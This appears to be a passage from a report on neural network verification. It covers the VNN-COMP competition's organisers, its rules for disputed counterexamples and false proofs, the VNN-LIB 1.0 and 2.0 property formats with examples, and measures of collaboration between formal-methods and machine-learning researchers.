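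Methods have moved between the two fields more readily than people from both have entered the competition. All teams ran on ordinary processors in 2020, but the top three in 2022 used graphics cards. By 2024 the organisers saw the best tools converging on one design, bound propagation on a graphics card inside a branch-and-bound search. The 2026 report describes the leaders in the same terms. Bak's older tool nnenum added bounds in the style of CROWN, one of the papers behind the winning tool. Vibecheck uses techniques from the same series of papers, as does Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, and SuperSimple runs on the winning team's software library.

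Some ideas have also moved in the other direction. When α,β-CROWN finishes part of its search, it can turn the result into a constraint that shortens the rest. This closely resembles clause learning, which satisfiability solvers have used for decades. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines clause learning itself with approximations of the network's output.

The contest has led to at least one direct exchange between the two sides. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou, a formal-methods tool, could give false results on a benchmark of vision transformers. Marabou passed part of the problem to a commercial optimiser, which could report that there was no solution even when counterexamples existed. A talk about Marabou would probably not have revealed the error. Marabou's developers thanked their rivals in the 2024 report and said they were working on the issue.

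Benchmarks bring in a wider range of people than tools do, because people who need a verifier can propose a benchmark without building a verifier themselves. The α,β-CROWN team has proposed several, and Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. A group from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos supplied networks that predict settings for power grids. The sentence benchmark came from Ekaterina Komendantskaya and three colleagues, who had all written with her about language processing for FoMLAS.

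### Who runs it

The table lists the chairs of VNN20 for 2020 and each yearly report's authors after that. Most of the authors' names come from the publication list on VNN-COMP's home page.

| Year | Organisers |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Taylor Johnson, Changliu Liu |
| 2021 | Stanley Bak, Johnson, Liu |
| 2022 | Bak, Christopher Brix, Johnson, Liu, Mark Müller |
| 2023 | Bak, Brix, Johnson, Liu |
| 2024 | Bak, Brix, Johnson, Haoze Wu |
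| 2025 | Bak, Brix, Hai Duong, Thomas Flinkow, Johnson, Konstantin Kaulen, Lukas Koller, Tobias Ladner, Edoardo Manino, ThanhVu Nguyen, Wu |
| 2026 | Bak, Julien Girard-Satabin, Johnson, Kaulen, Ladner, Manino, Nguyen, Ben Wooding, Wu |

Johnson has been an organiser throughout and Bak since 2021. Both come from formal methods, as do Wu and Nguyen. No established researcher from machine learning alone has been an organiser in any year. Liu works on robotics, Müller belonged to the Zurich group, and Kaulen's research is the closest to machine learning among the current organisers. The team grew after the organisers invited volunteers in October 2024, but mainly with people from formal methods.

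Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report also competed that year, and their teams entered seven of the 13 tools. The field is so small that the people willing to run a contest often have a tool to enter. The organisers limit the risk of bias by automating the runs and publishing the scoring scripts and result files, and no organiser was on the winning team. Still, machine-learning researchers who want to change the rules have to persuade a committee drawn largely from formal methods.

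### Competition papers and the AAAI lab

SAIV began publishing competition papers in its proceedings in 2025 as a new reward for participants. The organisers took the idea from SV-COMP, an older competition for software verifiers. Nguyen chaired the committee, whose members came from the tool teams, so competitors reviewed each other's descriptions.

The first teams to write papers had to submit them by 15 May, two months before the tools were due, so they could not report their competition results. The NeuralSAT, NNV, PyRAT and SobolBox teams published papers. The α,β-CROWN team did not, although it had won every contest since 2021. This is consistent with formal methods and machine learning researchers valuing Springer papers differently.

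The second change was a four-hour lab on the contest at AAAI, an AI conference, in Singapore on 21 January 2026. Eight organisers, including Johnson, Kaulen, Liu and Manino, ran it for benchmark proposers, tool developers and "the Broader AI Community". The first half introduced verification, the contest and its file formats, and ended with questions. After the break, participants could follow demonstrations in their web browsers, including how to run a verifier, turn a network and a property into a benchmark, and prepare a tool for the evaluation system.

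A lab like this suits machine-learning researchers better than a paper session does, because they can bring a network and leave with a benchmark. But there is little sign so far that the lab brought in new teams. Six tools were new in 2026. Organisers had worked on three of them (Vibecheck, SuperSimple and n2v). David Shriver, who made Agate, was behind an entry from the University of Virginia in 2021, and Elena Botoeva, one of Bright's two developers, had been on another team in 2024. Only ACT, from the University of New South Wales, came from a group with no obvious earlier link to the contest, and its leader works on program analysis. The lab took place only six months before the tool deadline, so the 2027 entries will be a fairer test.

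### Wrong answers and disputed counterexamples

The reports list hundreds of wrong answers in some years, but many of them are formatting errors. In 2024 the organisers penalised NeuralSAT and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, for correct answers in an unexpected format. NeuralSAT finished last with zero points, and the organisers later added corrected results to the report. In 2026 Agate had 955 wrong answers, compared with one for the winner, and its developer blamed a late bug that spoiled the counterexamples.

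Rounding causes a harder problem, because two machines can add up the same network's values slightly differently. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results, one with an exact check and one with a small tolerance. The rankings in the two sets differed only in fifth and sixth place.

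The organisers tightened the rule for 2026. The counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the same software. If that output violates the property, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but its answer no longer counts against other tools.

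The property $y \le 1$ holds for the small network $y = |x|$ on $[-1, 1]$ from the beginning. Suppose a tool offers $x = 1.0000005$ as a counterexample. A check that tolerated small input errors would accept it and penalize every tool that had proved the property. The new rule rejects it because $x$ lies outside $[-1, 1]$.

The property $y \le 1.00005$ also holds, but at $x = 1$ the output is only 0.00005 short of violating it, which is within the tolerance. A tool that reports $x = 1$ as a counterexample gets full points, and so does a tool that proves the property, although the two results contradict each other. The organisers call the rule a compromise and accept that borderline cases will remain. It seems reasonable, since a false counterexample can no longer harm a tool with a correct proof.

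False proofs are a bigger weakness, because the organisers notice them only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, tests many well-spread inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it can answer that the property holds. Das calls such an answer "high-confidence but unsound". Under the exact check in 2025, SobolBox still received credit for 1,122 answers that a property holds, compared with 1,074 for PyRAT, a verifier based on abstract interpretation.

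When the organisers allowed the small tolerance, more counterexamples from other tools counted, which made 382 of SobolBox's answers wrong. Kaulen and colleagues report that its total fell only from 593.3 to 529.0. At a penalty of 150 points each, 382 wrong answers should have lowered the total far more, so a benchmark score evidently can't go below zero. A tool that has already lost all its points on a benchmark can therefore keep guessing without losing more.

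The organisers have responded to this problem with benchmarks whose correct results are known in advance. Manino built one from 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution. He turned each formula into a network that can reach a certain output only if the formula has a solution, so a tool's wrong answers can be detected. The α,β-CROWN team contributed SoundnessBench, with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. This would remove the need to trust any team's code, and formal-methods researchers have long done it with satisfiability solvers.

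### Letting participants choose the benchmarks

The vote gives each team a reason to support benchmarks that its own tool can handle. The effect was visible in 2025, when benchmarks with a vision transformer, an object detector and a large image classifier all ended up in the extended track, where they did not count toward the ranking. These networks are closer to what machine-learning researchers use than a small controller with five inputs.

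The organisers address this with the extended track, where a benchmark needs only one vote to be scored. In 2026 the teams also moved seven of the nine extended benchmarks from 2025, including those three, into the regular track. Four of the six benchmarks in the 2026 extended track were new and used only the latest version of the property format, which some tools could not read.

Even the more ambitious benchmarks are small by machine learning standards. The largest network in 2026, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was also the largest in 2022. The vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters because their proposers shrank them to make them easier to verify. Current tools can also solve most of the instances. In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 94%, and SuperSimple, which tries an attack and then a quick incomplete proof, solved 46%.

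Nguyen and Linhan Li found a way to make old benchmarks harder. Their program, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is more difficult to verify. Suppose that the input $z$ of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The unit then just passes $z$ on, and a verifier never has to split it into cases. But one can also write

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \text{ReLU}(z - 2) - \text{ReLU}(2 - z) + 2 ,$$

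and both units on the right receive inputs that change sign. (The identity illustrates the idea and may differ from their construction.) This makes for a good test of verifiers, but it does nothing to bring in the larger networks that machine-learning researchers care about.

Teams may tune their tools to each benchmark, so a high rank shows what a tool can do when its developers tune it. A machine-learning researcher who downloads it for a new network may get much worse results. Brix and colleagues raised this problem in their review of the first three years and suggested restricting tuning. They also proposed repeating a hard benchmark every year to measure progress, giving tools many properties at once, and testing more strictly for false proofs. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports list all four proposals as future plans, although the benchmarks with known answers are a start on the last one.

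### Taking part from a distance

Teams don't have to attend SAIV, so they can enter, win and describe their tools in the report without meeting another participant. This makes it easier for machine-learning groups to compete, because they don't have to pay for a trip to a verification conference or choose between SAIV and ICML. It also removes the main occasion for them to talk to formal-methods researchers.

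Brix and colleagues counted both the presentation of the results and the online discussions of rules and benchmarks as opportunities to meet. Unlike a workshop talk, the discussions require people from different groups to agree on something. But they are mostly about file formats, time limits and bugs, and a team can send one student to take part.

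## Shared file formats for networks and properties

For each problem in VNN-COMP, a tool reads a network from an ONNX file and a property from a VNN-LIB file. Verification researchers adopted ONNX from machine-learning practice. VNN-LIB, which they created themselves, grew out of the meetings and became a shared standard, mostly among people who build and test verifiers.

### How VNN-LIB began

VNN-LIB has no clear founding date. At VNN19 in March 2019, Clark Barrett and Armando Tacchella agreed to lead a benchmark collection, which is the earliest trace of it. Barrett had already co-written the standard for SMT-LIB, the input language for SMT solvers.

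VNN-COMP then spread the format. Its website listed progress on VNN-LIB among the contest's goals and cited SMT-LIB as an example of common formats helping a field advance. In 2021 the organisers made ONNX and VNN-LIB compulsory, so competing tools had to be able to read VNN-LIB and anyone submitting a problem had to write it in that format.

Tacchella's group at Genoa and Sassari presented the written description of VNN-LIB at FoMLAS in Paris in July 2023, when the competition had already used a preliminary version for two years. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) argued that problem libraries linked to competitions, such as SMT-LIB, had done a lot for automated reasoning. They hoped to repeat that success, but warned that a neural network is harder to describe in a standard way than a logical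 formula.

Their version covered 21 ONNX operations, enough for most VNN-COMP benchmarks. They left out operations whose meaning they did not consider well understood, and postponed support for residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. But the competition had included residual image classifiers in 2022, so in practice the benchmark files defined the format more than the document did.

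The group also built CoCoNet, a graphical program for people outside the verification field. Users can draw a network or import one from PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, then attach a property and save both in the standard formats. They don't need to know VNN-LIB in detail.

### What each format describes

An ONNX file describes a network as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, together with the trained weights. Developers mainly use the format to run a network in a different framework from the one it was trained in. This also helps verification, because a verifier can analyse the same file that a company puts into its product.

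VNN-LIB 1.0 takes its grammar from a small part of SMT-LIB that covers linear inequalities over real numbers, joined by "and" and "or". Unlike an SMT-LIB file, which is self-contained, a VNN-LIB file states a property of a network stored separately in the ONNX format. Its meaning therefore depends on ONNX, which the verification community does not control.

Take the network from the beginning, $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and the question whether $y$ is at most 1.5 for every $x$ between −1 and 1. In version 1.0, the assertions are:

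```
; the allowed inputs
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
; an output that breaks the property
(assert (> Y_0 1.5))
```

The operator comes first, so the last line means $y > 1.5$, the opposite of what the user hopes to prove. A solver searches for values that make all the assertions true at once, so the user has to describe a counterexample:

$$\neg\,\forall x\,\big(x \in \phi \Rightarrow f(x) \in \psi\big)\;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\;\exists x\,\big(x \in \phi \,\wedge\, f(x) \notin \psi\big).$$

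The answer "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, means that no such values exist, so the property holds. It is the correct answer here. If 0.9 replaces 1.5, the correct answer is "sat", and the solver has to supply a counterexample such as $x = 1$. Newcomers can easily confuse the two, because "sat" sounds as if it means that the property is satisfied.

Queries about images are much longer, because every input value needs its own lower and upper bound. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line in mathematical notation but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. The largest image classifier in the 2026 competition has 150,528 input values, so the bounds alone require 301,056 inequalities.

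### Four faults in version 1.0

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four faults in the first version of the VNN-LIB format: no formal syntax, too little expressive power, no number types and no semantics.

Without a formal syntax to define valid files, developers wrote solvers that accepted incompatible variants. Demarchi and colleagues allowed two ways of numbering array entries and required variable names to match those in the ONNX file. Roy and colleagues describe a different convention, in which names starting with X always refer to inputs and names starting with Y to outputs. David Shriver's Python package *vnnlib* accepted more files than the example reader Stanley Bak had written for the competition, so a file that worked with one could fail with the other.

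Even a small gap in what a tool can read can change its answer. Ladner and colleagues report that Shriver's own tool, Agate, could not handle strict inequalities in the 2026 contest. Suppose a user wants to prove the true property $y \le 1$ for the example network. The correct negation is $y > 1$, and the answer is "unsat". If the user writes $y \ge 1$ to suit such a tool, the answer is "sat", because $y$ is exactly 1 at $x = 1$, and the true property appears false.

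Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input array and one output array, so users who wanted to compare two networks, or two runs of the same one, had to merge them into a single ONNX file. The solver then analysed a merged network that was not meant for deployment, and it could not reuse its results for one copy when analysing the other.

Several competition benchmarks contain workarounds of this kind. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Bak wanted to check that the output of an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a linear function of its input. VNN-LIB could not express this relation, so they added a connection that copies the input to the output. The power-grid benchmark needs sines and cosines to test whether a prediction obeys the physics, so its proposers built those calculations into the network. In both cases the verifier must analyse extra layers that exist only because of the file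 format.

The third fault concerns arithmetic. Version 1.0 gave users no way to say whether they meant real numbers, which most verifiers use, or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use. An artificial network shows the danger:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x + 16777216) - 16777216, \qquad x \in [0.6,\, 1].$$

In exact arithmetic $y = x$, so $y$ is always at least 0.5. But 32-bit floating-point numbers skip every odd whole number just above 16,777,216. A computer that uses them rounds the sum back to 16,777,216 and outputs 0 for every $x$ in the range. A verifier that uses real numbers would prove a property that the running network always violates. Trained networks rarely have such large weights, but Kai Jia and Martin Rinard have shown how to use rounding errors to refute robustness claims for realistic networks too.

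Finally, version 1.0 had no semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem. Without one, nobody can prove that a solver, or a program that writes queries for it, is correct. Ambiguity also arises easily. Read literally, the 2023 description has the user list the safe outputs, but the competition treats every file as the description of a counterexample. A file that asserts the true property $y \le 1.5$ for the example network therefore gets the answer "sat", which counts as a violation.

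The description is also inconsistent about how array entries are numbered. It says that one of the two numbering schemes follows row-major order, which counts along each row in turn. In a table with two rows and three columns, counting from zero, the entry in row 0 and column 1 should then be number 1. For this table, the printed formula reduces to $k = i_1 + 2i_2$, where $i_1$ is the row and $i_2$ is the column, which makes the same entry number 2. A developer who followed the text and one who followed the formula could therefore constrain different pixels.

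### The making of version 2.0

The repair started as a project for two master's students, Ann Roy and Allen Antony. They worked on a new version under Matthew Daggitt, a formal-methods researcher at the University of Western Australia, with help from the original Italian team. On 31 July 2025, Daggitt sent a first draft to the VNN mailing list in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) and offered interested groups meetings of up to an hour. He hoped VNN-COMP would adopt the standard in 2026. The new version was released on 14 December.

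Roy and colleagues thank 16 people outside the team for suggestions. Eight of them have helped run FoMLAS or VNN-COMP, including Taylor Johnson, Guy Katz and Christopher Brix, and several others build competing tools. By the rough classification used in earlier sections, none of the 16 is an established machine-learning researcher. The team describes the response as "overwhelmingly positive", but this is its own account and covers a fairly small circle.

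Daggitt also tried to make the change easier for tool developers. In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), he announced ready-made readers for C++, Python and Julia, which he said ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. He also planned for a team of students to offer to upgrade existing solvers. Shared readers are probably the most effective way to eliminate incompatible variants, since tools that use the same code to read files accept the same files.

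The example looks like this in version 2.0:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The user now declares a network called `f` whose input and output are each an array containing one 32-bit floating-point number. "Sat" and "unsat" mean the same as before. The names `f`, `X` and `Y` need not match any in the ONNX file, because the solver matches inputs and outputs by their order. A developer can therefore re-export the network with different internal names without rewriting the property.

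A query can also declare several networks. The next one asks whether the output of the example network ever falls when the input rises:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [1])
  (declare-output W float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (<= V[0] 1.0))
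(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

The answer is "sat" because the output drops from 1 to 0 between $x = -1$ and $x = 0$. The `equal-to` line specifies that `f` and `g` are the same file, so the solver can reuse its bounds. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Users can also refer to values inside a network, which version 1.0 did not allow.

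### A semantics that does not depend on one ONNX release

Roy and colleagues could not define what a query means without defining what a network means, but ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. They therefore listed what any network format must supply, which they call a network theory. The list includes the number types, the arrays, the network files, a way to refer to values inside a network, and a function that gives the mathematical meaning of each file. If a new ONNX release adds a number type, the theory for ONNX has to be updated, but VNN-LIB stays the same.

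The typing rules use this list to reject badly formed queries before a solver starts. Both sides of a comparison must have the same number type, and an index must lie within the declared array. For example, the constant 0.5 can be compared with a 32-bit floating-point variable but not with an integer.

The semantics then says when a query is satisfiable. Let $N$ be the declared networks, $M$ the files that the user supplies for them, and $A$ the set of assertions. For any choice of inputs $X$, running the networks gives every declared variable a value. Write $\Delta(N, M, X)$ for this table of values. The query is satisfiable if

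$$\exists X:\;\; \bigwedge_{a \in A} [\![ a ]\!]_{\Delta(N, M, X)} ,$$

that is, if some choice of inputs makes every assertion true. In the first query above, the choice $X = 1$ gives $Y = 1$, so the last assertion fails. The same happens for every other allowed input, and the query is unsatisfiable.

Most existing solvers ignore floating point, so a strict standard would have excluded them. The team therefore added a special type, `real`. A user who writes it in place of `float32` lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers and accepts that the result may not hold for the running program. The risk remains, but anyone reading the file can see it.

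The team also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a programming language that can check proofs. This guards against contradictions and gaps in the standard. Other researchers can build on the Agda version to prove that a solver or a query generator is correct, but it does not by itself show that any existing solver is correct.

### What version 2.0 leaves open

The biggest gap is in ONNX itself. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explained convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, in one sentence, which says only that the operator takes an input and a filter and "computes the output". For some other operations, it referred readers to software such as NumPy or PyTorch. The network theory isolates this problem without solving it. Until somebody writes down what each operation computes, the function that should give the meaning of an ONNX file is missing,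 and a proof about a query is only as exact as the definition of convolution built into the solver.

Since 2024, a working group on a safety-related profile of ONNX has been trying to define a subset of the format's operations. It had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote their paper. The work that Critical Software and its partners announced for SAIV in 2026 has much the same aim.

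Version 2.0 supports addition, subtraction and multiplication but not sines or cosines, so the power-grid benchmark still needs its extra layers. Users still have to negate their properties by hand and write separate bounds for every pixel. Solver developers have proposed further extensions, including a common format for the proof certificates that VNN-COMP's organisers want tools to produce.

### Version 2.0 in the 2026 competition

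VNN-COMP adopted the new version in 2026, alongside the old one. Every benchmark came in both versions except the four new ones in the extended track, which made up 200 of the 3,618 instances. Judging by their names, these four cover the new features: two are variants of ACAS Xu that compare networks or inputs, one has nonlinear constraints for cruise control, and one has several kinds of input.

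Every benchmark in the regular track also had a version 1.0 file, so a tool could compete for the ranking without reading version 2.0. The four new benchmarks are a better test of adoption. Six of the 13 tools entered at least one of them: α,β-CROWN, CORA, n2v, PyRAT, SuperSimple and Vibecheck. That is fast adoption for a standard only seven months old, though entering a benchmark does not mean solving it. PyRAT's developers extended their method to handle relations between several networks, while SobolBox still accepted only version 1.0. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

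Developers don't have to support every feature at once. Version 2.0 includes a command for solvers to report what they can handle, for example only queries about a single network. The VNN-LIB Solver Database collects these reports, so users can search for tools that support features such as convolution and polynomial constraints. This could help machine-learning researchers who have a network to check but don't know the tools. VNN-LIB's Python reader can also convert new queries into the form used in earlier competitions, so older solvers can handle the simpler queries.

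### Languages built on top of the formats

People who specify properties professionally rarely want to write thousands of inequalities, so two projects let them work in a more convenient language and leave the low-level queries to a program. CAISAR, from the French research agency CEA, extends a language for verifying ordinary software. Vehicle, by Daggitt, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and others, is a functional language whose types record the size of every array. The next table compares both with VNN-LIB, based on accounts by Cordeiro and colleagues and by Roy and colleagues.

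| What a user can write | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 | CAISAR and Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property of several networks | No | Yes | Yes |
| "For every input", without negating by hand | No | No | Yes |
| One statement about a whole image | No | No | Yes |
| A property for every image in a data set | No | No | Yes |

Vehicle also addresses what its developers call the embedding gap. An engineer thinks of a distance in metres, but the network usually receives a rescaled number, and a VNN-LIB property can only refer to that number. If the network divides distances by 1,000, a rule about aircraft 500 metres apart becomes a rule about the input 0.5, and a mistake in the conversion gives a valid proof of the wrong property. Vehicle can export a proven property to Agda, where the user can combine it with a proof about the rest of the system. CAISAR connects to more solvers than Vehicle does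 and can use several of them together.

Both projects are front ends that come from formal methods, and they depend on a common format more than the solvers do. Without one, a front end needs a separate translator for every solver, while a solver can keep a private input language. The projects' developers have therefore pushed hardest for version 2.0.

### Use by machine-learning researchers

Machine-learning researchers use ONNX every day, mostly for purposes unrelated to proofs. By contrast, Cordeiro and colleagues depict VNN-LIB as part of the verification pipeline only, and write that training methods start from properties stated informally. There appears to be no published count of how many ICML or NeurIPS papers on robustness or certified training use VNN-LIB, so any estimate of its adoption there has to rely on indirect evidence.

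The α,β-CROWN team, which comes from machine learning, had to write VNN-LIB files for all the benchmarks it proposed to the competition. In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen wrote them for a benchmark on certified training. He trained six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test properties for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, the tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, and on 14% of those for the hardest network. Kaulen turned 60 problems on these networks into a benchmark because better training is of little use if nobody can finish the proofs. Researchers like him use VNN-LIB to get a dozen tool teams to work on their problem.

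Researchers have much less reason to use the format outside the competition. Specifying local robustness takes only an image, its correct class and a radius. A researcher who trains in PyTorch can pass these directly to a bound-propagation library that also runs in PyTorch, without writing 10,000 files. The format is useful when the property is complicated or when several tools have to check the same one, but a typical paper on certified training involves neither.

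Formal-methods developers have moved towards machine-learning software. Johnson's group at Vanderbilt rewrote its MATLAB verifier in Python as n2v, with direct support for PyTorch, to make it easier for both communities to adopt. ACT also supports PyTorch, and Agate and Bright use JAX, another machine-learning framework. Using the tools of the larger machine-learning community may do as much to bring the two communities together as a common property format.

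TorchLean is an example of machine-learning researchers taking up formal methods without relying on VNN-LIB as their main language. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users define and train a network inside Lean, a theorem prover, with commands modelled on PyTorch's. Two of the six developers, Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, lead the α,β-CROWN team. The developers tested the system on examples in the competition's ONNX and VNN-LIB formats, among others, but they consider exporting to ONNX a source of error. For example, an exporter may record only the operations used in one run and so miss a branch in the program.

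TorchLean gives the network a single definition $G$ and interprets it in several ways: $[\![G]\!]_{\mathbb{R}}$ over real numbers, $[\![G]\!]_{\text{Float32}}$ in floating point and $[\![G]\!]_{\text{Interval}}$ for computing bounds. Lean can then check a certificate from an outside verifier against the same definition that the user runs. For the operations it supports, TorchLean thus provides the kind of meaning that ONNX lacks. However, the network has to be written in Lean or imported into it, and the proofs do not cover the fast code that runs on graphics processors.

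## Co-authorship and hiring across the two communities

Joint papers and appointments are better evidence of closer ties between the two communities than shared file formats are, but they are harder to count. A team can read ONNX and VNN-LIB files without ever talking to anyone from the other field. Writing a paper together takes months of contact, and hiring someone is an even bigger commitment.

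### Published counts

No published study seems to count papers written jointly by formal-methods and machine-learning researchers, though a thorough search might find one. The two most closely related studies count other things.

*Application of AI to formal methods* (2024) covers the use of AI to help formal methods, which is the reverse of network verification. Of the 191 contributions it includes from a five-year period, 94 (about half) appeared at venues focused on AI, 49 at software engineering venues and 40 at formal methods venues. These categories overlap, since a conference on AI and theorem proving counts towards two of them. The figures are weak evidence of collaboration, because a logician can publish at an AI conference without a co-author from AI.

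*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) counts a paper under a country if at least one author works there. The United States has 56 papers, Germany 10 and the United Kingdom 9. The same rule would suit a count by home community, formal methods or machine learning, but papers list only authors' employers, so someone would have to work out each author's community from earlier publications.

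### Two measures

A small count can fill part of the gap. The first measure is the joint share of a meeting's papers:

$$\text{joint share} = \frac{\text{papers with at least one author from each home community}}{\text{all papers}} .$$

Authors whose home community is listed as "both" count toward neither side. The classifications are the same provisional ones used in the earlier tables, based on authors' affiliations and best-known work.

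The second measure is the overlap between two meetings. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of people with a role at each one, then

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,\,|B|)} .$$

The overlap is 1 if everyone in the smaller set is also in the larger one. Dividing by the smaller set makes sense here because WFVML had six times as many speakers and authors as FoMLAS had reviewers. Dividing by the larger set would give only about 16% even if every reviewer had also been a WFVML speaker or author.

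### The same people in Baltimore and Haifa

WFVML met in Baltimore on 22 July 2022, and FoMLAS opened in Haifa nine days later. ICML's programme lists 91 people who gave an invited talk or had a paper at WFVML. The table compares them with four groups at FoMLAS.

| Group at FoMLAS 2022 | People | Also spoke or had a paper at WFVML | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme committee | 15 | 6 | 40% |
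| Authors of printed papers | 29 | 1 | 3% |
| Everyone with a known role | 58 | 7 | 12% |
| The same, plus all organisers of VNN-COMP | 61 | 10 | 16% |

The volume by Isac and colleagues lists the committee and contains the printed papers. For the other talks, FLoC's *FoMLAS on Monday, August 1st* (2022) lists all authors, but FLoC's *FoMLAS on Sunday, July 31st* (2022) lists at most the presenter. The last two rows therefore omit co-authors for five talks, and including them would probably lower both percentages.

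The six committee members are Clark Barrett, Suman Jana, Alessio Lomuscio, Corina Păsăreanu, Gagandeep Singh and Hoang-Dung Tran. Jana and Singh gave invited talks in Baltimore, and the other four had papers there. ICML lists Tran as "Dung Tran", so that match is based on the name. The seventh person is Haoze Wu, then in Barrett's group at Stanford, who had a paper at each workshop. Counting the competition's organisers adds Stanley Bak, Taylor Johnson and Changliu Liu.

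Seven of the ten come from formal methods, Singh from both formal methods and machine learning, Jana from security and Liu from robotics. The overlap consists largely of formal-methods researchers who took their work to ICML. No researcher purely from machine learning also had a role at FoMLAS.

The first two rows show that senior people who review for FoMLAS often had work presented in Baltimore, while the groups that wrote its printed papers mostly did not. Even 40% is low compared with the overlap within formal methods, where the 2022 FoMLAS committee and the 2024 SAIV committee overlap by 87%.

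Jana gave a talk with the same title at both workshops, "Efficient Neural Network Verification using Branch and Bound". According to the abstract for Haifa, which FLoC published, he described how the verifiers behind α,β-CROWN compute their bounds. In outline, suppose that the tool has split a problem and is working on the branch where the input $z$ of some ReLU is at least 0. It needs a lower bound on an output $f$ within that branch. For any number $\beta \ge 0$,

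$$\min_{x:\; z(x) \ge 0} f(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x}\,\big(f(x) - \beta\, z(x)\big),$$

because inside the branch $\beta z$ is never negative, and the minimum on the right runs over more inputs. The right-hand side no longer mentions the split, so bound propagation can handle it. Take $f(x) = x$ and $z(x) = x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. With $\beta = 0$ the bound is −1, and with $\beta = 1$ it is 0, the exact answer.

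The tool searches for good values of $\beta$ by gradient ascent on a graphics processor, much as developers train networks, and so avoids slower optimisation software. Listeners in Haifa would have known the case splitting and those in Baltimore the gradients, so one talk could serve both audiences without their having to meet.

### Papers with authors from both fields

Joint papers are rare at all four meetings in the next table.

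| Meeting | Papers | Joint papers | Joint share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WFVML 2022 | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| FoMLAS 2022 | 17 | 1 | 6% |
| WFVML 2023 | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| SAIV 2024 | 9 | 1 | 11% |

A more generous count would add two FoMLAS talks, one with the language researcher Verena Rieser and one with Singh, and raise that workshop's share to 18%.

For comparison, suppose that the established authors at WFVML in 2022 had chosen partners without regard to field. Seven of the 23 papers came from formal methods and ten from machine learning. If a paper has two established authors, drawn at random in those proportions, the chance of getting one from each field is

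$$2 \cdot \frac{7}{23} \cdot \frac{10}{23} \approx 0.26 ,$$

or about six papers out of 23. Nobody chooses co-authors at random, of course, and most people write with colleagues from their own group. But one paper is a long way below six, at the meeting where the two fields were most evenly represented.

The joint paper from that workshop is *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. Wu, Barrett and Păsăreanu came to it from formal methods, and Alex Robey and Hamed Hassani of the University of Pennsylvania from machine learning. The four other co-authors include George Pappas, who works mainly on control. Robey, Hassani and Pappas had already trained networks to imitate natural changes in an image, such as snow or poor light, and Barrett's group had a verifier.

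The paper combines these two pieces of work. A trained generator $g$ takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $\delta$ that controls the change, and the property to prove is

$$\arg\max_i f(g(x,\delta))_i = t \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

Since $f$ and $g$ together form one larger network, the problem resembles ordinary local robustness. It is harder to verify because generators often contain sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that existing verifiers approximated poorly. The team starts with a loose approximation, and the verifier searches for a counterexample. If the network behaves correctly on the one it finds, the tool tightens the approximation just enough to exclude that false counterexample. Model checkers have used this method for decades. The proof covers only changes that the generator can produce, so if the generator was trained on snow, the proof doesn't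 cover hail.

*Self-correcting Neural Networks for Safe Classification*, at FoMLAS the same summer, describes a layer that reorders a classifier's scores. Klas Leino wrote it with five others. FLoC (2022) lists two of them, Păsăreanu and Ravi Mangal, at Carnegie Mellon, where Leino also worked. All six except Mangal had published together at ICLR in 2021, on certifying local robustness.

According to the abstract, the added layer keeps the original network's accuracy whenever the rules allow, and it takes less than a millisecond even on networks with millions of parameters.

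The joint paper from WFVML in 2023, which ICML lists under Anton Xue, Rajeev Alur and Eric Wong, also came from a single institution, the University of Pennsylvania. The three studied explanations that name the features behind a decision, such as the image patches that mattered most. An explanation of this kind should be stable, meaning that revealing a few more patches does not change the predicted class.

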